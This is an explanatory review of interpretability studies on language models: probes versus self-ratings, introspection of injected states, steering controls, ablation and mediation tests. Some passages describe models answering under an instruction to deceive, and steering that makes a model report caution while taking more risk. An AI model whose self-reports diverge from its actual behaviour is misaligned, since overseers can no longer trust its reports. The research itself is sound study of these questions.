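Each model answered 20 or 24 questions under two opposed sets of instructions, such as to be sad and to be happy. The difference between the activations for the two sets of answers gave the direction of each probe. The eight models and four concepts make 32 cases, each with its own probe.

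Martorell and Bianchi validated the probes in two ways. First, they steered pairs of responses in opposite directions and asked another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which one sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It chose the intended response 63 to 97 percent of the time, with a median of 82 percent. Second, they returned to the ten-turn conversations and told the models to respond, for example, "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way. They then removed the instruction from the text and scored the new responses. The scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 cases, and significantly in 31.

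They took four readings around each rating question. For a question asked after the model's fourth response, these were:

- **Prior**, the average probe score over the fourth response
- **Start**, the score at the single token where the fourth response begins
- **Post**, the score after the rating question, at the token where the model's answer begins
- **Next**, the score at the token where the fifth response begins, in the original conversation without the rating question

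Prior and Start describe the state before the question, and Post describes the state after it. Next shows what the state would have been if the conversation had continued as usual.

### The mixed model, term by term

Ratings and probe scores both drift over a conversation, and the 80 ratings of one state on one topic, ten from each model, are not independent. The researchers dealt with both problems by fitting a mixed model for each concept, which can be written as

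rating = a + b · probe + g · log(turn) + topic + conversation + c · log(turn) + error

The terms are:

- a, the average level of the ratings for one language model
- b, the change in the rating that goes with a change in the probe score, again estimated separately for each language model
- g, the language model's average drift, on a logarithmic scale because most of the change comes early
- topic, an amount that all eight models' ratings share when they discuss the same topic
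- conversation, a lasting difference between one conversation and the others
- c, the amount by which one conversation drifts faster or slower than average
- error, whatever is left

The result of interest is b. If b is 0.11, a turn with a probe score one standard deviation higher tends to have a rating 0.11 standard deviations higher, after accounting for the other terms.

### The rating follows the state after the question

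These are the averages over the eight models:

| | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating from turn 1 to 10, in points | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| Change in Prior score from turn 1 to 10, in SD | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.33 | +0.64 |
| b with the Prior score | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| b with the Post score | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Post minus Next, after a question about the state, in SD | −2.81 | −5.27 | −1.10 | +2.96 |
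| Post minus Next, after a question about length, in SD | −2.85 | −5.23 | −1.44 | +2.74 |

As the conversations went on, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe scores for all three fell. These opposite trends hide some of the link between the ratings and the scores, whereas drift usually makes unrelated quantities look linked. Without the turn terms, 11 of the 32 associations with the Prior score were significantly negative and only 7 were significantly positive.

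With drift accounted for, the rating was still only weakly associated with the state before the question. In the 13 cases where that association was positive and significant, the Prior score explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variance in ratings within conversations. The Post score, measured after the question, explained an average of 13.6 percent in the 19 cases where its association was positive and significant. Keeping only significant cases inflates both figures, and the two sets of cases differ, so comparing all 32 cases is fairer. Across all 32, the Prior score explained 1.0 percent and the Post score 8.4 percent.

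The question also shifted the probe score, with a median absolute difference of 3.1 standard deviations between Post and Next across the 32 cases. Some averages in the table understate the shifts in individual models because increases and decreases partly cancel. For example, the focus score fell by 4.8 in Llama 3B and rose by 3.8 in Gemma 27B.

The question lowered the scores and also changed how the turns ranked by score. If it had lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and the rating could still have reflected the earlier state. The correlation between Start and Next, which are a whole turn apart, was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the concept, while the correlation between Post and Next was between 0.00 and 0.17.

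Questions about length or formality shifted the scores about as much as questions about the model's state did, and on average in the same direction. Asking the model about its feelings is therefore probably not what changes its state. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that any rating question in their format has this effect.

The one-digit answer format offers a simpler explanation than a change of mood. The instructions for the bored responses included "Keep responses minimal", and those for the impulsive ones called for snap judgements and minimal deliberation. A one-digit rating is a minimal response, so we would expect a model about to give one to score lower on interest and higher on impulsivity, as it did. Sofroniew and colleagues' readings at the colon likewise mostly reflected the reply to come. A researcher could test this explanation by asking for the rating at the end of a long, friendly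 paragraph and reading the score where the paragraph begins. If brevity causes the shift, most of it should disappear.

This would change how we interpret the shift, but the ratings would still be a poor measure of the model's state before the question, because they hardly follow that state.

### Which state does the rating follow?

A self-rating of focus should be more closely associated with the focus probe than with the other three probes. With the Post scores, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases, while random matching would give 8. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

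A second comparison was slightly more favourable. The researchers took each rating's association with its own probe and subtracted its association with the strongest other probe. The average difference was −0.08, compared with −0.15 when they shuffled which probe belonged to which rating (p = 0.013). Ratings therefore matched their own probes slightly better than randomly assigned ones, but the match was too weak to make a wellbeing rating a measure of wellbeing in particular.

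Similarity between probe directions explains little of the other probes' associations. It accounted for 3 percent of the variation in them, and the correlation between the probes' Post scores accounted for 11 percent. The ratings seem to have something in common that the probes lack, since wellbeing and focus ratings from the same turn correlated at 0.42, while the corresponding Prior scores correlated at −0.05.

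The models' self-ratings were also associated with the ratings they gave when asked about the assistant in the third person and about the user. For wellbeing, the association was 0.39 with the assistant rating and 0.27 with the user rating. For focus, it was 0.31 with the assistant rating and 0.38 with the user rating. The models may mostly be rating how well the conversation is going. That would fit both the overlap between concepts and the overlap between assistant and user, though the study doesn't test this directly.

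### Why steering works anyway

The researchers replayed 40 of the conversations while steering along the direction for the state in question. In 25 of the 32 cases, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction, and in two it moved the opposite way. Going from negative to positive steering raised the wellbeing rating by an average of 2.1 points and the other ratings by 0.9 to 1.0.

Steering shows that the rating can respond to a direction, which doesn't prove that the models report the states they are in. The rating may respond at least as strongly to other directions, and this direction may not account for the ratings a model gives in ordinary conversation.

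Suppose a focus rating is the sum of a wellbeing score and a focus score, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Steering the focus score up by 1 raises the rating by 1, so the steering test succeeds. But across ordinary turns, the rating correlates at 0.97 with wellbeing and only 0.24 with focus. A better test would steer along each of the four directions and record all four ratings every time. It might show that steering along one direction also changes other ratings, since in the earlier version of the paper, steering Llama 3B along the focus direction also shifted its average wellbeing rating.

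A comparison with random directions gave mixed results. In Llama 3B, steering along the probe direction moved the rating more than any of 20 random directions did for interest, focus and impulsivity, but 7 of the 20 moved the wellbeing rating more than the wellbeing probe direction did. In Llama 1B, only the wellbeing direction moved its rating more than all 20 random directions did. Some random directions changed that model's ratings by almost 4 points.

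The timing of the steering affected the self-ratings more than its size did. Martorell and Bianchi steered Llama 3B either up to the end of its last response or from the rating question onwards. Steering before the question shifted the probe score over the response by at least nine standard deviations, but the ratings for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity changed by 0.04 points or less. The focus rating changed by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 when the steering lasted throughout. Steering from the question onwards produced most of the effect of steering throughout for every concept.

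This agrees with the correlations and is stronger evidence, because the researchers set the earlier state themselves. It comes from one small model, though.

### Other explanations for the weak link

Bad probes would produce weak associations everywhere. The two validations make it unlikely that bad probes are the whole explanation, but they tested strong contrasts. A probe can separate the happiest possible response from the saddest by 3 standard deviations, the median separation in the study, and still order ordinary turns badly. The study didn't test the probes on a graded series of slightly, fairly and very happy responses. If a probe ordered those correctly and the self-rating still didn't track it, poor measurement would be a much weaker objection.

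The Start score rules out one explanation for the difference between the Prior and Post scores, which is that the Prior score is averaged over a response while the Post score comes from one token. The Start score also comes from one token, but its association with the rating was close to the Prior figures, at 0.14 for wellbeing and 0.02 to 0.04 for the other concepts.

Another possible problem is that the question asked how the model felt at that moment, while the Prior score describes the response it had just written. The researchers tried asking how it had felt while writing that response. The association with the Prior score rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for three concepts and didn't change significantly for wellbeing. The association was still no higher than 0.11 for any concept.

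The stronger association after the question may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe could partly be picking up the answer the model is about to write. The Post score comes from the token where the answer begins, and by then the model has probably started to work out which digit to write. The scores taken after the question about length fit this explanation. Their association with the wellbeing rating was only 0.07, compared with 0.33 for scores taken after the wellbeing question. But these results fit equally well with Martorell and Bianchi's conclusion that each rating follows the state its own question produces.

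The alternative that is hardest to exclude is that the model accurately reports a state the probes miss. It might represent its wellbeing along some other direction, or in a form that no single direction captures. The study can't rule this out, and neither could any other study based on four linear probes. But this explanation would also have to account for why the ratings of different states are so similar, and why the ratings of the user resemble the self-ratings.

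Larger models didn't follow the earlier state any better. The average association with the Prior score did not change significantly with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the much larger models that companies now deploy.

### An earlier version reached the opposite conclusion

The earlier version reported that the models could introspect. Using 40 conversations and mainly Llama 3B, it found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and the probe scores taken before the question. For Llama 8B, the correlations were 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but the corresponding associations in the current version are 0.07 and 0.11. Martorell and Bianchi do not explain the change.

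Better statistics may be one reason the correlations are lower in the current version. The earlier correlations pooled all ten turns, so drift and lasting differences between conversations could have inflated them. But at the first turn alone, the earlier correlations were still between 0.26 and 0.65, while a similar comparison in the current version gives an average of 0.13 over all models and concepts. The change in statistical model therefore can't account for the whole difference.

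The measurements must have changed as well. Llama 3B's interest and focus scores rose over the conversation in the earlier version but fall in the current one. The researchers replaced the conversations, moved three of that model's four probes by one or two layers and changed how they calculate the directions. Running the old probes on the new conversations would show which of these changes mattered. Until someone does this, the reversal calls for some caution about both versions, although the current one has more models, more conversations and stricter comparisons. The earlier version, for instance, checked its probes against random directions, which are much easier to beat than the probes for the other three states.

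### Models that notice an injected state

Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes report on their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a "thought" might have been injected into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials, he then injected a direction for a known concept. When the direction came from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to be related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

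Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the layer and strength of the injection were right. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed and may have made up the other details in their reports.

In another of his experiments, the model's answer depended on a state from before the question. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The self-ratings almost entirely lacked this kind of access to an earlier state.

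Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and they inject a concept at one of them or leave all ten alone. The model has to name the position or answer "none". The prompt text is the same in both conditions, and only the first token of the answer is scored, so the model can't pick up clues from its own writing.

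Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These figures overstate accuracy for concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the model located best in a preliminary test. Llama 3.1 8B also gave many false alarms, correctly answering "none" in only 63 percent of trials without an injection. Injecting random directions of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the successes.

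Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. One group, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, help select the position. Resetting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still supplied the position.

These results are compatible with the failure of the self-ratings because the tasks require different abilities. To name a position, a model has to detect that something changed and where, but it doesn't have to identify what changed. Other experiments that Martorell and Bianchi review found that models can do the first without the second. To give a useful wellbeing rating, a model has to identify one state among several and judge how much of it is present, on turns that differ only slightly. Lindsey's models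 did name the concept in some trials, but a 20 percent success rate with strong, artificial injections is little evidence of how well models can identify small, natural differences.

The contrast probably depends on what the model is asked. The wellbeing question doesn't ask whether anything unusual has happened, so a model could register the disturbance and still give its usual number. Model size doesn't explain the contrast, since the models in the position task fall within the size range of the self-rating study. The strength of the disturbance doesn't explain it either, at least in Llama 3B, where a shift of nine standard deviations before the question hardly affected most ratings.

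Lindsey's criteria for introspection also help explain why steering can change a rating that isn't a good self-report. He requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, but not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just being pushed towards a word. If someone stimulates the neurons for "love", a model that has begun "I am thinking about" may finish with "love" without having recognised anything. Steering towards happiness could raise a wellbeing rating in the same way, by making high digits more likely.

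Researchers could test both abilities in Llama 3B with the steering that Martorell and Bianchi have already used. They would steer only before the question, then ask for a rating in half the copies and, in the other half, ask whether anything unusual had happened. Unsteered copies would give the rate of false alarms. If the model detected the steering but its ratings stayed the same, it would have access to the change without using it in the rating.

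## Changing the signal to see whether behaviour follows

When a researcher raises the dose in a message, everything that depends on the dose changes with it. Steering changes the signal directly and leaves the message alone. Suppose steering along the "afraid" direction makes a model tell someone who has taken 500 mg of Tylenol to call an ambulance. The size of the number, the length of the prompt and the urgency of the wording can't have caused this, because all three are the same with and without steering.

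Steering can introduce confounders of its own, though. A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes, and a direction built from frightening stories may also contain whatever else those stories have in common. Steering experiments therefore need controls, starting with one for the size of the push.

### The size of the push

Wu and colleagues steer with the formula

h′ = h + c · |h| · (d / |d|)

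where h is the activation, d is the direction and |h| is the length of the activations at that layer. Dividing d by its own length means that c alone sets the size of the push, as a fraction of the activation. If activations are typically 200 units long and c is 0.5, the push is 100 units long, however long d was.

Most directions are nearly perpendicular to a model's activations, so a push with c = 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees. A push with c = 1 turns it by 45 degrees, and one with c = 8 turns it by 83 degrees, which leaves little of the original direction.

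### Controls for a steering experiment

A convincing experiment includes most of these checks:

- Random directions of equal size show what any push would do.
- Directions for related concepts show whether the effect is specific. Wu and colleagues required a "Paris" direction to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, and a "Tokyo" direction to do the reverse.
- Reversing the sign should reverse the effect. A push that merely damages the model is likely to have a similar effect both ways.
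- The text has to stay coherent, since a broken reply reveals little about fear or danger.
- The researcher should choose the layer and strength on some examples and report results on others.

Comparisons between steering directions and random directions can depend on how the size of a push is measured. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) steered three models along directions for empathy and scaled each push by how much activations naturally vary along that direction. This made the random pushes smaller, and they barely changed the text. When the pushes had the same length, random directions changed the text about as much as one of the empathy directions did.

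The number of random directions also matters. Jisun compared another empathy direction with 12 random ones, and it outperformed all of them in two models. A direction with no special effect would still rank first among 13 about 8 percent of the time.

A coherence check is least useful when the model only has to choose between two letters. The researcher compares the probabilities of A and B, and one will be higher even if the model can no longer write a sensible sentence.

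### Steering a choice between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues used such a choice to test whether emotion signals affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They listed 64 activities, ranging from working with a human as a genuine partner to planning a terrorist attack. They asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs and recorded which letter it favoured.

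To turn these choices into one number per activity, they used Elo ratings, a system from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often A will beat B:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (actual result − expected result), and B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If both start at 1,500 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1,516 and the loser to 1,484. An activity rated 400 points above another should win about 10 times out of 11.

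"Be trusted with something important to someone" had a rating of 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" had 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" had 583.

The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with the rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. Both correlations could just reflect the wording, because pleasant words might raise the blissful score and also make an activity more attractive.

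To test this, they steered on the words describing half of the activities, with c = 0.5, and left the other half unsteered. Steering towards "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. They repeated this for 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion's score had correlated with the ratings, the more steering towards that emotion shifted the ratings in the same direction (r = 0.85).

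Steering has a larger effect than these shifts suggest. The 64 published ratings average exactly 1,500, as expected if any points one activity gains are lost by others. If the average also stays fixed under steering, the unsteered half must have fallen by 212 points on average when the steered half rose by 212. A steered activity that was previously rated equal to an unsteered one would then lead it by 424 points and win about 92 percent of the time. If the steering used "hostile" instead, it would win about 3 percent of the time.

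Pushes of the same strength had opposite effects, which general disruption can't easily explain. The evidence for particular emotions is weaker, because an emotion's pleasantness correlates at 0.76 with how strongly its score tracks the ratings. The 35 results may therefore largely repeat one finding, that Claude prefers activities with pleasant emotions added.

The steering strength is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the fraud activity with "blissful" steering at 0.3, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude losing track of what it was choosing. The researchers also plot the shifts at other strengths, and the shifts at weaker strengths are better evidence for an effect on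 preferences.

### A replication with the opposite sign

Hong repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before steering, Llama's correlations were almost the same as Claude's, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering towards "content" lowered the ratings by 4.6 points, and steering towards "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 emotions shifted the ratings in the expected direction, and the correlation that was 0.85 in Claude was −0.962 in Llama.

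Hong treats the size of this correlation as evidence of a robust causal structure with an inverted sign, but it may reflect just one difference between two groups of emotions. He chose the 35 emotions whose scores correlated most strongly with the ratings, so they probably fall into a strongly positive group and a strongly negative one, with little in between. If every emotion in the positive group lowered the ratings by about 4 points and every emotion in the negative group had no effect, the correlation would be close to −1.

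The shifts are also tiny. On the usual Elo scale, if the steered half fell by 4.6 points and the other half rose by the same amount, an even choice between them would become about 48.7 percent to 51.3 percent.

Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. In his account, positive emotions raise the ratings of helpful activities as expected, but lower those of aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones so much that the average falls. His main evidence is that steering towards "grateful" raised the ratings by 0.5 points in an earlier version with only four categories of activity, but lowered them by 4.5 points in the version with eight.

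This explanation is possible, but his other results don't fit it well. Only 12 of the 32 steered activities come from the three negative categories. If the other 20 stayed level, those 12 would need to fall by about 12 points each to produce the average. Yet Hong reports that "content" steering lowered most of the activities. If he means the steered ones, at least 17 fell, including at least five that should have risen or stayed level. Hong does not report the average shift in each category, which would settle this. His post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes the code and data as available for inspection, so someone could calculate it without rerunning the model.

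The choice of layer may also explain the small shifts. Hong steered at layer 21 of 32. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the correlation with preference was much the same at every layer. They suggest that the model uses its middle layers to read the emotion from the activity's words. Llama may already have passed on the relevant information from those words by layer 21, so steering there would come too late to have much effect.

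Hong attributes the small shifts to Llama's weaker preferences and calculates that its ratings span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But this calculation compares the averages of Llama's categories with Claude's individual activities. In his plots of individual activities, Llama's ratings run from about 400 to 1,600 and Claude's from about 500 to 3,000. Llama's range is therefore roughly half as wide as Claude's, but its shift for the pleasant emotion is 46 times smaller.

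Hong also chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was the only model in his small preliminary tests whose steering worked in both directions, with all ten signs correct. In the full experiment, the signs reversed. Picking the best of several small tests often produces a result that doesn't replicate, and shifts of half a point may not have a stable sign.

Other evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 8B does not generally respond to emotion steering in reverse. In *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered the model along axes for pleasantness and arousal. The emotional tone of its text changed steadily with the strength of the steering, and they could raise or lower its rates of refusal and sycophancy. Choosing between activities is a different behaviour, so these results don't refute Hong's explanation. Still, his set-up should be tested at several layers, with random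 directions for comparison, before anyone draws conclusions about Llama's safety training.

### Whether larger models are easier to steer

Wu and colleagues show how the choice of units can contribute to a false trend. They steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris and measured the probability of the first token of the target word. At first they kept each direction at its original length, multiplied it by the same number in every model, and added it at the same relative depth. The effect grew steadily with model size, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

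But the strength of this push varied between models. The unscaled direction was 12 to 27 percent as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore expressed the push as a fraction of the activation's length and measured the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo. They also used some of their 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, and tested on the rest. Steering still worked in every model, but the effect grew by only 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

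That interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size, because it comes from resampling the concepts. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. Treating these five averages as the data gives almost the same slope but an interval from roughly −3.7 to 4.3. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. Wu and colleagues say only that they can't exclude a moderate rise.

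They also conclude that correcting any one of the units, the measure or the settings removes the trend, but their comparison supports this only for the measure. They used the corrected measure with all four combinations of units and ways of choosing settings, and found no significant trend in any of them. To show that correcting the units is enough, they would also need to test the corrected units with the original measure.

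The effect of steering also depended on its strength. It rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, then fell as stronger steering damaged the model's output. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so a comparison at c = 1 could test one model below its peak and another well above it. A researcher who increases the strength in steps for a dose test should expect similar damage at high strengths. If warnings become rarer there, that doesn't show that the signal suppresses them, since the model may just be losing the ability to write them.

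Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a push set to a fixed fraction of the activation's length can still affect two models differently.

### Deleting what a probe reads

A researcher can also delete a signal instead of adding to it. To delete a direction, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

where d has length 1. This takes away only what the model has already computed, so it avoids the oversized pushes that steering can involve.

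Tiwari and colleagues deleted the whole direction of their truth probe, which changed 18.1 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting only the 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed two-thirds as many.

Although features with large weights in this probe have little influence on the answer, the features that contribute most to its score do seem to influence behaviour. The two groups differ because a feature with a large weight adds little to the score if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the score, deleting them disturbed the score most and also changed the most answers, at 17.6 percent. Only 3 of these features were among the 16 with the largest weights, so weight alone is a poor way to identify the features behind the score.

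Deleting the 16 features that mattered to both changed some answers but didn't make the model more honest. It was right 40 percent of the time under the instruction to deceive, and 33 percent after the deletion. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times to begin with, but 12 percent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones. The deletion therefore mainly made the model less inclined to say "True", which a count of changed answers alone would not show.

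Deleting more features could also weaken the test. The share of changed answers reached 31 percent with 96 shared features deleted but fell to 10 percent with 126, because deleting the extra features moved some answers back to the original.

### Reported risk and risks taken

A direction can influence how a model describes itself without influencing its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two games from psychology. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and each card brings a gain or a loss. In the other, it decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The models also filled in a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

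The researchers built directions from four kinds of material. They steered each way along a direction, took the difference in the answers, and divided it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. They counted an effect as real if it exceeded 3.5 of these units in the expected direction. The median effects were:

| Source of the direction | Risk taken in the games | Risk reported in the questionnaires |
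|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions of people produced no real effect on behaviour in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Stronger steering didn't change this. A researcher who tested such a direction only on questionnaires could easily conclude that it controls risk-taking.

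The instructions seemed to affect both, but they contained phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for surface cues, including large quantities and answer format, and removed them from the steering direction. This left only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour, compared with 74 percent for directions built from the model's own choices.

This check is useful, but it may remove too much. The game measures risk by how many cards are turned over, so a direction for large quantities overlaps with the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that quantity cues may be part of the intended policy.

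The directions built from the model's own choices may instead be too narrow to represent risk. They kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game, so they may just represent how many cards to turn over. In that case, their separation from the self-report directions is less surprising, because a model that merely favours a higher number in one game has no obvious reason to describe itself as reckless. The study clearly shows that control over self-report doesn't imply control over behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that models have two separate representations of risk.

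The directions that moved behaviour and those that moved self-report were nearly at right angles, and they kept 92 to 102 percent of their effects after the overlap was removed. They can therefore be combined with opposite signs. Depending on the model, 69 to 89 percent of these combinations moved reported and actual risk in opposite directions, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

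Directions in a model's activations can be at right angles and still depend on the same later processing. In one study, the directions derived from instructions hardly overlapped with those derived from the model's choices, and removing the overlap left 92 percent of their effects on behaviour. But deleting one set from the activations at every layer and token left the other with only 61 or 40 percent of its effect, depending on which set was deleted.

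### Who scores the behaviour

Even a well-controlled intervention can give a misleading result if the scorer responds to something in the reply other than the behaviour being measured. Jisun deleted a direction for recognising another person's feelings from every layer of Gemma-2-9b. GPT-4o then rated the understanding shown in the replies from 1 to 7, and a classifier trained on labelled conversations scored it from 0 to 2.

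Both scores fell, but so did the average length of a reply, from 100 words to 66. Jisun compared the replies with ones written after the deletion of random directions, before and after adjusting for length and for the prompt:

| Scorer | Change before adjustment | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.40 | −0.13 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.08) |
| Classifier | −0.20 | −0.19 (95% interval −0.35 to −0.03) |

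GPT-4o rated longer replies higher, by about 0.0067 points per word. At that rate, a reply 34 words shorter loses 0.23 points, which is more than half the original drop. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens of a text, so words beyond that point can't raise the text's score.

Because the deletion shortened the replies, the adjustment may also have removed part of the effect Jisun wanted to measure. Cutting every reply to its first 50 words before scoring would keep long replies from scoring higher just because of their length, without a statistical adjustment. However, the scoring would then miss any understanding the model expressed later in the reply.

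The classifier is also coarse. It never chose the middle of its three levels across 617 test items, and it failed to separate 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they described the person's feelings. Jisun therefore did not treat a flat result from adding the same direction as evidence of no effect. In any graded test, if the scores don't change as more of the direction is added, the researcher should first check that the scorer can detect a change of the expected size.

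Even when a scorer passes this check, it may be unclear what a change in its score means. Adding a direction for sharing someone's feelings raised the classifier's emotional score in Qwen2.5-7B by 0.29, about a quarter of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The gain was 8 percent of the gap in Llama and 4 percent in Gemma. The classifier may give higher scores to emotional vocabulary, and the six human raters could not reliably identify the warmer reply even in pairs that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. It is therefore still unknown whether people would notice more empathy.

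### When a push works but the signal hardly varies

As with the self-ratings, steering along a direction can change behaviour even if that direction matters little without steering, for example because the signal varies very little on its own.

In the preference experiment, the "blissful" scores of the 64 activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosines, like the study's other scores, a push with c = 0.5 would raise a score near zero to about 0.45, roughly eight times the whole natural range. The researchers steered at several layers, so the total push may have been larger. That push gave the steered activities an advantage of about 424 points over the others. If the effect grew in proportion to the push, the natural range of the blissful score would account for about 54 points, compared with the 2,364 points between the most and least preferred activities.

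This is only a rough estimate. Small pushes may have more effect for their size than large ones, and in ordinary use the blissful score changes together with many other emotions, whose effects could add up. But the signal could have a strong steering effect and a strong natural correlation with preference while causing only a few percent of the difference in preference.

### Swapping the signal between levels

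A researcher can change the signal from its value at one level of a graded series to its value at another, to measure how much of the natural difference in behaviour between those levels depends on the signal. This tests for mediation, meaning that the input affects the behaviour through the signal.

Take a pair of Tylenol messages, one about 1,000 mg and one about 9,000 mg. The researcher runs both and records the "afraid" score of each at the colon before the reply. They then run the 9,000 mg message again, but change its activation so that it has the score of the 1,000 mg message:

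h′ = h + (low score − high score) · d

where d has length 1. With the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a high-dose activation of (2, 2, 3), the score is 3.6. To lower it to 0.6, the researcher subtracts 3 times the direction, which gives (0.2, 2, 0.6). Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The change is also no larger than the one that the dose produces naturally, so there is no strength to choose.

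Suppose the model urges medical help in 10 percent of replies to the low dose and 90 percent of replies to the high dose. If swapping the low-dose score into the high-dose message reduces the high-dose rate to 66 percent, the swap has removed 24 of the 80 percentage points between the two doses. The signal then carries 30 percent of the dose's effect, at least at that layer and token.

The researcher should also put the high score into the low-dose message, because raising a signal can give a different result from lowering it. If either of two signals is enough to trigger a warning, lowering one changes nothing, but raising one in a harmless message produces a warning. If the model needs both signals, lowering one stops the warning, but raising one alone has no effect.

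A full graded series makes the test more informative. The researcher can give every message the score of the lowest dose and plot the replies again. If the curve becomes flat, the dose affects the replies through the signal across the whole range. If the replies still switch to emergency warnings at 5,000 mg, something else causes the switch, even if the signal affects how strongly the model words its warnings.

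A failed swap doesn't always count against the signal, because later layers can use attention to read the dose again from the message and restore the score. To check for this, the researcher can swap the whole activation at the same place. If the reply still doesn't change, the information reaches it by another route and the location is wrong for the test. The researcher can then hold the score at its new value in all later layers and tokens.

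Wider changes are more likely to cause damage. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted their 12 surface-cue directions from all activations, steering almost stopped affecting the model's questionnaire answers, but its answers without steering changed too. The deletion may have just made it harder for the model to produce a rating. Deleting the same number of random directions left the steering effect intact, so random deletions alone would not have revealed this problem.

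Swapping scores between series can also help separate danger from the size of the number, which swapping within the Tylenol series can't do because the direction may contain both. In the desert series, 1,000 ml of water is dangerous and 9,000 ml is much safer, while the Tylenol series is the reverse. The researcher would put the score from the 1,000 ml message into the 1,000 mg message, then do the same for the 9,000 messages. If the score tracks danger, the model should give more warnings at 1,000 mg and fewer at 9,000 mg. If it tracks number size, the replies should change little, because the numbers match. If the desert messages had higher scores for some unrelated reason, the swap would push the replies the same way at both doses.
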